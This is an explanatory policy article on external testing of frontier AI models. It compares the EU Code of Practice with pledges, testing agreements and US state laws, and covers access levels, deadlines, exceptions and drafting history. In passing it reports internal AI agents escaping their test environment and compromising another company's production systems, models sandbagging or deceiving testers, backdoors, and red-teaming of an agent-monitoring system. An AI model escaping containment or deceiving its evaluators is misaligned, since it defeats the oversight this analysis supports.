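# External evaluation of frontier AI models: the EU Code of Practice compared with the Seoul commitments, the UK and US testing agreements, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

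## What external evaluation is and how the regimes can be compared

External evaluation is when a person or organization outside the company that built an AI model tests it. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because they might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or might act against the wishes of the people running them. The evaluator can be a non-profit such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a security firm, a university group or a government institute.

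For years developers decided for themselves whether to let outsiders test their models. Since 2023 companies have made pledges and signed testing agreements with institutes in the UK and the US, the European Commission has issued a code of practice, and California and New York have passed disclosure laws. Under these regimes, a third-party test might be a few days of typing questions into the product that customers use, or three weeks inside the developer's own monitoring systems.

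### Why a developer's own tests may not be enough

Developers know their models best and test them extensively, but they also profit from selling the models whose safety they judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

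An honest developer can also miss things. A test may find no dangerous capability because the model lacks it or because the testers did not know how to draw it out, and colleagues who use the same methods tend to miss the same problems. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in the UK and the US found safety problems in pre-release tests, which the developers then fixed before launch. This is probably the best evidence that outside tests add something to developers' own, although it comes from developers that had volunteered for testing.

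There are also claims that nobody outside the developer can check. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer that reports results only with its safeguards switched on. The model then looks less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards, and readers can't tell this from the published score. An evaluator can find out by testing the model without the safeguards.

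Outside testing has drawbacks, some of which grow as evaluators get more access. An evaluator could leak a method for bypassing safeguards, or work out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a long test can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, controlled interfaces and practices from other industries can deal with most of these problems, though they concede that developers may lack staff with the experience to run these measures.

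A harder objection is that outside evaluators may not be very independent of the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer controls the terms whether it merely opts in to a test or pays for it. If it opts in, it can still restrict what the evaluator reports, and if it pays, the evaluator has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when financial auditors depend on a few large clients for their income. A weak outside test could even do harm if readers take it as evidence that a model is safe.

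Kalkar and colleagues also doubt that the model is the right thing to test. The same model may screen job applicants in one firm and draft emails in another, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. Brundage and colleagues argue instead that when a developer fixes a fault in a model, every product built on that model improves. Much depends on the risk in question. The setting is the most important factor in hiring discrimination, but the model's own knowledge matters a great deal when the risk is that it could help someone with a pathogen. The regimes compared here deal mainly with dangers on that scale, and the objection about who sets the terms applies fully to these regimes.

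### Four activities that people confuse

A developer might promise to check, before every release, whether its model could help a novice grow a pathogen. A private evaluator can run that test under contract and report the results. A government institute does much the same work at public expense. The two most important institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025). Neither is a regulator, and developers take part by agreement.

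An auditor, in the sense used here, instead asks whether a developer follows its own rules or the law, for example whether it ran a check when it promised to and acted on the result. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. A regulator can ask all these questions with legal force. The European Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and recall them apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

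The differences matter because a good result in one activity does not imply a good result in another. A company can fully follow its own rules while the rules are too weak. An evaluator can correctly clear one model while the company runs a riskier one internally. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a sound finding about a part as a finding about the whole. To avoid this error, they want "frontier AI auditing" to cover both the models and the company's conduct, so they use "audit" more broadly than most laws do.

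They also prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to match the pace of development, while private auditors without public oversight could end up checking compliance only for show. The testing record of the two government institutes is some evidence against the claim about governments, at least for model tests.

### Depth of access

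The regimes can be compared by how deep the evaluator's access goes, when the evaluator gets it, and what happens if the developer refuses. Depth means what the evaluator can see and use, and it is easiest to picture as a ladder of increasing access.

The lowest level of access is the public interface, open to any customer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reasonably argues that an informative audit needs at least the ability to query a system, since the answers show how it behaves in practice. But the developer has trained the finished product to refuse certain requests, added filters and capped the number of queries. If the product refuses to explain how to culture a virus, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer.

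A helpful-only version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, removes much of that doubt. It shows what a user could get out of the model if the safeguards failed. Evaluators may also see the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. To the extent that this text reflects what the model is doing, it helps evaluators tell a refusal from a real limit, and it may contain dangerous reasoning that the final answer leaves out.

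With deeper access, the evaluator can look inside the model and change it. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next word or word fragment. Evaluators can use them to calculate how likely an answer is instead of asking the same question many times and counting the answers, which gives a firmer estimate from fewer runs. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, and evaluators can search them for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. It can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not reach, which gives a better upper bound on what the model could do. Queries alone are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper,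 Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the source that the 2026 literature relies on for this point.

None of this reveals how the company runs its models. For that, an evaluator needs the developer's own test results, incident reports and records of decisions, as well as interviews with staff. With these, the evaluator can catch cherry-picked results and gaps between written policy and practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts at this kind of evaluation. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices after internal agents had escaped their test environment and compromised the production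 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The OpenAI case shows that a higher rung on the ladder does not always include the access given by the rungs below it. The investigators worked on site but could not query the model involved, which any customer of a released model can do. They also had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Two scales published in January 2026 grade access more formally. Both use terms from Casper and colleagues. Black-box access covers queries and answers, grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to the model. Charnock and colleagues separately rate access to the model, information about it and time, and combine the ratings into Access Levels (AL). Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit can support, in AI Assurance Levels (AAL), and list the access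 each level requires. On both scales, each level adds to the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and people | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters that can be switched off | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling | Methods behind the developer's own tests | 20 business days or more |
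| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective | Full internal test reports, breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days |
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, logits | Written statements, interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to key systems, all safeguards removable | Safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments | Months at least |
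| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models | Any system, process or decision | Several years |
| AAL-4 | Weights and training data, with tamper-evident logs | Short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Continuous |

Researchers define black-box and grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as black-box access and logits as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues place both in AAL-1, alongside black-box queries, but their glossary classes both as grey-box. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "black-box testing" in a company's report unless the company also lists what the evaluators could access.

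Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the EU Code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. They interpret AL1 as the minimum for companies that have signed the Code, but acknowledge that other interpretations of it are possible.

Current practice is near the bottom of both scales. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users, while a few had more. Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Cost partly explains this. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these figures are very uncertain. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value and would not detect deliberate concealment.

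### Timing

External evaluation can take place before the developer uses the model internally, before release, at release or afterwards. Evaluation before internal use used to get little attention. The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for it, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own internal tests and a check tied to a release date might have come too late. Most of the EU Code's deadlines nevertheless depend on placing on the market, which is when a developer first makes a model available in the EU.

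Test results can influence the decision to launch a model if evaluators have enough time before release. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. But if testing starts earlier, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version tested differs from the one released.

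An outside test done at release can inform the public but can no longer prevent the launch. Testing after release catches what earlier tests missed and what has changed since. Developers keep adjusting filters, tools and the model itself, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

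### Enforceability

A company that breaks a pledge risks its reputation, but pledges are often worded so loosely that they are hard to break. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind write "as appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for its provisions on having third parties replicate its tests, because the company itself decides whether such tests are needed.

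A contract or memorandum sets out what each party receives, but the terms are rarely public. If one party breaks them, the other can usually do little in practice except end the cooperation, which may hurt the evaluator more than the developer. Contracts can also restrict what the evaluator publishes.

Under a duty to disclose, a developer can be penalized only for a missing or false statement. A developer that invited no external evaluators can therefore comply with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act by reporting that it invited none. Under a duty to evaluate, a developer is in breach if it fails to arrange the test. The EU Code comes closest to a duty to evaluate, because signatories must, with some exceptions, have independent external evaluators test their models. Signing is optional, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, the EU law behind the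 Code. Any penalties would come from the Commission's powers under that law.

Deep access for evaluators does not necessarily come with a firm obligation to provide it. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which is deeper than most outside evaluators have had. Kalkar and colleagues already report tensions over what those evaluators may publish.

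### The regimes by date

- November 2023: the UK sets up the institute that is now UK AISI, which tests models by agreement with their developers.
- May 2024: companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges, at a summit in Seoul.
- August 2024: the US institute that is now CAISI signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- July 2025: the European Commission releases the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act.
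- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which obliges large developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators from January 2026.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, whose disclosure duties start in January 2027.

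## The EU Code: what outside evaluators must be given

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers external evaluation in its Safety and Security Chapter, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The independent experts who led the drafting had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they give OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they meant. Their statement is printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text.

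*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) places two separate duties on companies that sign the chapter. Before release, a signatory must have independent evaluators test the model. After release, it must give a number of independent evaluators free access to the model, whether or not they test it. The duties differ in the access required, the protection for evaluators and the exceptions, so a company can meet one and fail the other.

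### The test before release

The pre-release duty is in Appendix 3.5 and comes on top of the developer's own testing. It applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must assess four risks, plus any others it identifies for its model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer that hires a biosecurity lab has therefore not yet met the duty for manipulation, and one release may need several evaluators.

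Appendix 3.5 gives no date for outside evaluations, but two other passages together require them before launch. The opening of Appendix 3 makes these evaluations part of the "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", and Measure 1.2 requires signatories to carry out that process at least before placing the model on the market.

The process has four steps. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Evaluations are part of the analysis, so the developer should have the external results before it decides. An outside test therefore has some chance of affecting a launch, although the developer alone decides whether the risk is acceptable.

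The same two passages can require more testing later. Signatories must repeat the full process when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their original case for release no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or when further training has made the model materially more capable. They must also update the Model Report, the confidential safety report they give the EU AI Office, at least every six months for their most capable models, and they must complete the full process for each update. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe. When a developer's own change to a model triggers an update, the developer must finish the process before customers get the changed version. Developers can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a repeat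 will often involve less outside work than the original, and perhaps none.

The duty is much weaker before release. During development, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute. These tests do not have to meet Appendix 3, so no outsider has to take part unless the results lead the developer to begin a full process early. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without an external evaluation. The Hugging Face incident happened at this stage.

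### Access, information and time

Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluation teams need, and Appendix 3.5 extends the list to outside evaluators. Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. This is close to the highest level of access described earlier.

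How much deep access a developer must provide depends on the phrase "as appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define in the glossary as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The definition does not include inconvenience to the developer, so the phrase gives developers less room to avoid deep access than it seems to. Security is a better argument for refusing, because signatories must consider the risk that deeper access poses to the model's security. However, they must also put suitable protections in place for the evaluation, so a locked-down test environment will often be a more natural response than a refusal.

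A second argument for a floor seems stronger. External evaluators must test the model "pursuant to" Appendix 3 as a whole, including its standard for elicitation (drawing out what a model can really do). Under Appendix 3.2, the tests must at least match the skills of the people who might misuse the model. If realistic attackers could get around a model's refusals, an evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product can't meet this standard. A developer that offers only ordinary customer access would therefore probably fall short for most misuse risks.

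The argument is weaker for activations and gradients, because someone attacking a closed model through its public interface never sees them. A better basis for giving evaluators access to them is another part of Appendix 3.2, which calls for techniques that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. Whether that makes activations necessary depends on the model and the state of research. Charnock and colleagues place activations above the Code's minimum, a reading that fits the text reasonably well.

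Evaluators must also receive the model's specifications and system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results, as appropriate for the risk and the method. They need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They also need engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. The developer must ensure adequate staffing too, but it may take an outside evaluator's word that the evaluator's team is large enough.

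Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluators have time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, as appropriate for the risk and the novelty of the method. It gives 20 business days as an example, so a developer that allows five days breaks no fixed rule. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that allows much less would need to explain why its case is unusual, and would need a good explanation for a test of under a week, such as UK AISI and Apollo Research had for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

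The 20 days in the example cover designing the tests and analysing the results as well as running the tests, so the evaluator might have the model for only part of that time. A new experiment measuring how much a model helps novice volunteers in a laboratory could easily take longer than 20 days.

To qualify, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, have technical skill and experience in evaluating models, keep suitable information security protocols, and agree to protect any confidential business information it needs to see. Evaluators who could obtain unreleased model parameters may also have to pass a background check, because the insider-threat rules in Appendix 4.4 still apply when evaluators are given access.

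An evaluator must also be independent, meaning that it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free of its control when drawing conclusions. The glossary doesn't define when a fee becomes financial dependence. A single contract presumably doesn't count, since private evaluators could otherwise hardly work under the Code. It is much less clear whether an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer, the situation that worried Brundage and colleagues, would qualify as independent.

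### When a developer can skip the outside test

The duty in Appendix 3.5 has two exceptions. It does not apply to a similarly safe or safer model, meaning one that adds no material risk compared with a reference model. It also does not apply if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

Appendix 2 sets conditions for both models in the comparison. The reference model qualifies if it was on the market before 10 July 2025. A later model qualifies if it has been through the full process, the developer has judged its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report. In either case, the developer must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Code presumes that developers know their own models well. A competitor's model can serve as the reference model only if the developer has everything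 needed to assess it in full, including its parameters.

For the new model, Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks. The developer may ignore differences within a negligible margin of error, and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
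- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has grown.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for what it does not know about the reference model and for errors in measurement.

This exception is narrow for a new flagship model. A company that advertises its best coding model yet will struggle to show that the model is no better at cyberattacks than the last one. The exception is wider for small, cheap versions of an existing model and for minor updates, which seem to be the cases it was written for. It also applies to each risk separately. If the new flagship is better at coding but no more persuasive, the developer could skip the outside test for manipulation but would still need one for cyber offence.

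The exemption from external evaluation is wider than its conditions suggest, partly because models from before 10 July 2025 can serve as references even if no outside evaluator ever tested them. This matters less each year, because a 2027 model that scores no higher than o3 or Claude 4 Opus will be well behind the frontier.

The possibility of drift is more serious. A reference model must have completed the "full" process, but it is unclear whether a model counts if it skipped the external test because it was deemed similarly safe. If it does, a developer could release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the one before and exempt by comparison with it. The last could be well beyond anything an outsider has tested. The word "full" counts against this reading, and so does the requirement to disregard only gains that do not materially increase the risk, but the developer makes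 the comparison.

A reference model can also lose its status. The developer then has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped, and in the meantime the exempted model can stay on the market without an outside test.

The exception for a failed search applies when a developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts". The Code's example of such efforts is a public call open for 20 business days, and the developer must promptly notify the evaluators it has identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This should make a release somewhat harder to justify, but the Code does not specify how much harder, and a developer already confident in its own tests may not find it much of an obstacle.

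How often developers can use this exception depends on how many evaluators are available. Established evaluators exist for biological and cyber risks, and the largest developers already work with them, so it would be hard to claim that nobody was available. The claim may be more believable for manipulation. Demand for evaluators could also outgrow supply. The drafters warned in their statement that hundreds of models may pass the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and they urged the Commission to narrow the rules to the real frontier. If it does not, many more developers will be looking for the same few evaluators.

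Appendix 3.5 also doesn't prevent a developer from advertising early, offering little money or an unattractive contract, and then reporting that no evaluator accepted. The AI Office could reasonably object that this was not a real effort, but "early" is undefined and there is no standard for fair pay or terms. To qualify, an evaluator must agree to protect confidential business information. It should still be able to refuse a clause that gives the developer a veto over its conclusions, because that would conflict with the definition of independence.

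### Access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 applies. Under this measure, signatories must provide "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators with "adequate free access", presumably meaning free of charge, to three things:

- the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk in question;
- its chains of thought, if it has any;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, with its chains of thought where available.

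The developer can provide this through an online interface, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by letting anyone download the model's parameters. It may set different selection criteria and security measures for each of the three items. The list does not include activations or gradients, so evaluators can have less access to the model's internals after release than before it. Still, outside researchers rarely see a closed model's helpful-only version or hidden chain of thought, and access to these may be the most valuable thing the Code offers them.

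An evaluator under Measure 3.5 applies for access and decides for itself what to study. The developer judges the applications and must publish its criteria. The Code sets no deadline for a reply and provides no appeal for rejected applicants. It also doesn't define an "adequate number" of evaluators, so a developer might argue that two are enough. The exception for similarly safe models applies here as well. Failing to find an evaluator is not an excuse after release, however, because the developer has to give access only to those who apply.

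Signatories also promise not to take legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. A developer could not sue them or cut off their accounts in response. The protection lasts as long as the evaluators keep to five conditions:

- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
- They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do come across such data, they collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows.
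- They do not intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security.
- They do not use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or others. Publishing under a policy and timetable that both sides agreed beforehand does not count as a threat.
- They follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The last condition could let a developer silence evaluators with a slow procedure, so the Code limits the delay. The procedure must state that the developer cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code does not specify who decides what is exceptional. A longer delay is clearly justified for a finding that shows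 how to bypass safeguards against weapons questions, but it should not be allowed for one that merely embarrasses the developer.

The ban covers legal and technical retaliation, but a developer could still decline to hire a critical evaluator for the next paid test. The ban also appears only in Measure 3.5 and refers to the evaluators there. Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent for evaluators who test a model before release, although they have the most to lose from angering a developer. They get some protection from the definition of independence and from Measure 7.4, which lets evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. Both leave room for dispute over what the contract allows.

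The rules on data from external evaluations also change once a model is released. Before release, a developer may not undermine an evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluator's inputs or the model's outputs without express permission. After release, it may look at the results without permission, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it needs express permission to train its models on the inputs or outputs.

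The stricter rule before release makes sense. If a developer can read an evaluator's questions while the model is still changing, it can train the model to pass, which also makes the questions useless for the next model. A looser rule is reasonable after release, when companies already monitor the use of their products and a finding is most useful if the developer can act on it. The looser rule still has a drawback for evaluators, because a developer that studies their questions to fix a problem learns what they test for, even if it never trains on them.

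### What the AI Office and the public learn

The AI Office learns about external evaluations through the Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, a signatory explains in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. It also states whether and how external evaluators' input informed that decision, and could truthfully say that the input made no difference.

Under Measure 7.3, the developer reports all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with a description of how it ran and scored each test and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also describes the access and other resources that its own team and the external evaluators received. The AI Office can then see whether the external evaluators had less access, for example four days with the finished product when the internal team had two months with a helpful-only model.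 The developer may instead have the evaluators send the details of their access directly to the AI Office. This is probably a better check, since evaluators have less reason than the developer to overstate their access.

Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include "any available reports" from its evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations permit and without taking control of publication away from the evaluator. The developer does not have to obtain a written report, so the AI Office may have little to read if the evaluators give their findings only orally. The developer must also explain why it chose its evaluators or, if it used none, show that one of the two exceptions applied.

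The developer must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. Only national security laws justify redactions. The developer can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report needs to contain only the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5, which cover the reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The developer can send the test results, the description of the evaluators' access, their reports and the justification for having no evaluator later. A developer could therefore release a model without any external test, and for three weeks the AI Office might know only that no outside input had informed the decision to release it.

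The public learns much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level and omits anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code sets no deadline for the summary and does not require it to name the external evaluators, describe their access or disclose that there were none. Signatories need not publish a summary for a similarly safe model. People outside the AI Office will mostly have to rely on what developers and evaluators choose to publish.

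### A calendar for a release on 1 March 2027

Suppose a signatory wants to release a new flagship model in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. The model does not qualify as "similarly safe" for any risk. The signatory has no evaluator under contract and follows both of the Code's 20-day examples. The dates below treat every weekday as a business day, although some EU countries have a public holiday on 6 January.

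| Date | What happens | Status under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | Public call for evaluators opens | Example in Appendix 3.5 |
| Friday 29 January | Call closes after 20 business days | Example in Appendix 3.5 |
| Monday 1 February | External testing begins | Start date follows from the 20-day example in Appendix 3.4 |
| Monday 15 February | Last day to confirm the developer's safety framework, if it has none in force | Fixed at two weeks before release by Measure 1.1 |
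| Friday 26 February | Testing ends after 20 business days | Example in Appendix 3.4 |
| Monday 1 March | Release, with the full risk assessment complete and the Model Report due | Fixed by Measures 1.2 and 7.7 |
| Monday 22 March | Last day for a delayed Model Report | 15 business days after release under Measure 7.7 |
| Wednesday 1 September | Next Model Report due, if the model is still among the developer's most capable and no exception applies | Six months after a report delivered on 1 March, under Measure 7.6 |

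The 20-day periods only just fit. Between the close of the call and the start of testing, the developer has one weekend to choose evaluators, agree contracts and run any background checks. After testing, it has another weekend to read the results, decide whether the risks are acceptable and fix whatever the evaluators found. A weekend is too short for either set of tasks, so a realistic schedule has to start earlier. With two weeks for contracts and one week for the results, the call would have to open around 14 December 2026, or a few days earlier to allow for the Christmas holidays. A developer with standing agreements could skip the call, as most large developers probably will.

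The version of the model matters as well. Evaluators who start on 1 February can only test the version that exists that day. If the developer keeps training the model until late February, the evaluators' results describe an older version, and the developer has to judge whether those results still hold for the one it releases. Starting the evaluation earlier widens the gap between the tested version and the released one.

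If the call produces no qualified evaluator by 29 January, the developer can still release the model on 1 March without an outside test. It would have to allow for the added uncertainty in its risk decision, and the AI Office might not see the developer's explanation until 22 March.

The deadline for publishing vulnerabilities is separate. An evaluator with access under Measure 3.5 who reports a flaw on Monday 8 March could normally publish by 19 April, or by 21 April if Good Friday and Easter Monday do not count as business days.

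### How the duty changed during drafting

The European Commission issued the first draft for comment on 14 November 2024. The Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) credits it to the independent experts whom the AI Office had appointed to chair the working groups. Under this draft, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The draft listed no specific exceptions, but it also did not define "sufficient" or specify who counted as a suitable evaluator, and the broader commitment above this clause applied only "as appropriate". The drafters asked when outside testing might be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and how to allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

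Other clauses in the draft made the testing duty look more threatening to developers. Under these clauses, developers would have sent their safety reports to the AI Office before making the related decisions, and stated when a release needed input or authorisation from outside actors, including the AI Office. The draft did not make the AI Office's permission a condition of release, but companies understandably worried that it could lead to such a requirement.

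The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) records the objections in the drafters' explanation of their changes. Developers argued that there were too few mature evaluators for a strict mandate, that outside tests could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could become pre-approval in practice. Some respondents wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. Others, whom the drafters do not name, wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft and insisted on sufficient, mandatory external testing before deployment.

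The drafters conceded a good deal. Under the second draft, a developer needed external assessors for a risk only if it either could not provide sufficient evidence that its model posed no additional risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the tests required classified knowledge. Even then, it could rely on its own tests if a good-faith search for an assessor failed. The drafters also pointed out that the Model Report would be due only at deployment, and that developers could still disagree with an assessor's recommendations.

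These changes largely removed the concern about pre-approval, since the AI Office can hardly approve a release in advance if it receives the report on the day of release. For the same reason, it can't easily stop a bad release. The complaint about the shortage of evaluators was better founded, and it is still reflected in the exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one.

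The drafters report that few respondents objected to the rules for testing after release, and the second draft made them more specific. It introduced a "safe harbour" for evaluators who act in good faith. Its suggested indicators of compliance included access within 30 days of a formal request and freedom to publish after 60 days' notice.

The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exclude themselves from independent external assessment, which it called critical for meaningful scrutiny. It also welcomed a mechanism for sharing information before deployment, but wanted it to be more robust. It mainly complained that the safeguards had become considerably weaker since the first draft,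 covering a narrower range of risks and seemingly giving whistleblowers less protection.

The final text requires external evaluation unless the developer shows that an exception applies. A developer with a clearly more capable new flagship would have needed outside assessors under the second draft too, so the larger change is in how a developer shows that its model is similar to an older one. The second draft relied on what most AI safety researchers would expect of two closely matching models. The final text uses benchmark scores, conditions for the reference model and a safety margin, which are harder to interpret loosely. However, a developer whose model is similarly safe no longer needs outside help, even if it lacks expertise of its own.

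Evaluators gained the 20-day example and the specific list of model internals, where the second draft had only a promise to work towards deeper access for more evaluators. They also gained access to the helpful-only version after release and a shorter wait before publication. But the 30-day target for granting access and the AI Office's planned list of recognised assessors are gone. Evaluators who test before release lost the second draft's guarantee against retaliation. Developers no longer have to record in the Model Report where they disagree with an external evaluator's conclusions.

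## The EU Code: who is bound and what happens after a breach

The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act but not for breaking the Code itself, so the consequences of skipping an outside test depend on what the Act requires.

### What the Act requires without the Code

Article 55 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that puts the model on the market. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Article 55 does not specify who does the testing.

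Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, mentions both internal testing and independent external testing, as appropriate. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own. Read together, the two passages most naturally suggest that a provider can satisfy the Act with a good in-house test.

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act requires the use of external experts to test a very capable model. She may have been confusing the Act with the Code. A better argument for her view rests on the Act's phrase "state of the art". If leading developers routinely bring in outside evaluators, an evaluation without them may fall behind that standard. But the phrase describes protocols and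 tools, which concern how a developer tests and not whom it hires, so the argument is plausible but far from certain to succeed in court.

A company that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It does not have to appoint an external evaluator, but the Commission will probably compare its approach with the Code, which it has already judged adequate. A non-signatory with no outside testing would have to explain why, and would be in a weaker position than one that had let a government institute test its model.

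Signing the Code does not prove compliance either. Under Article 55, providers are presumed to comply only if they follow a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Until one exists, they may rely on a code of practice under Article 56 to demonstrate compliance, but Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that following the Code alone does not guarantee it. Companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

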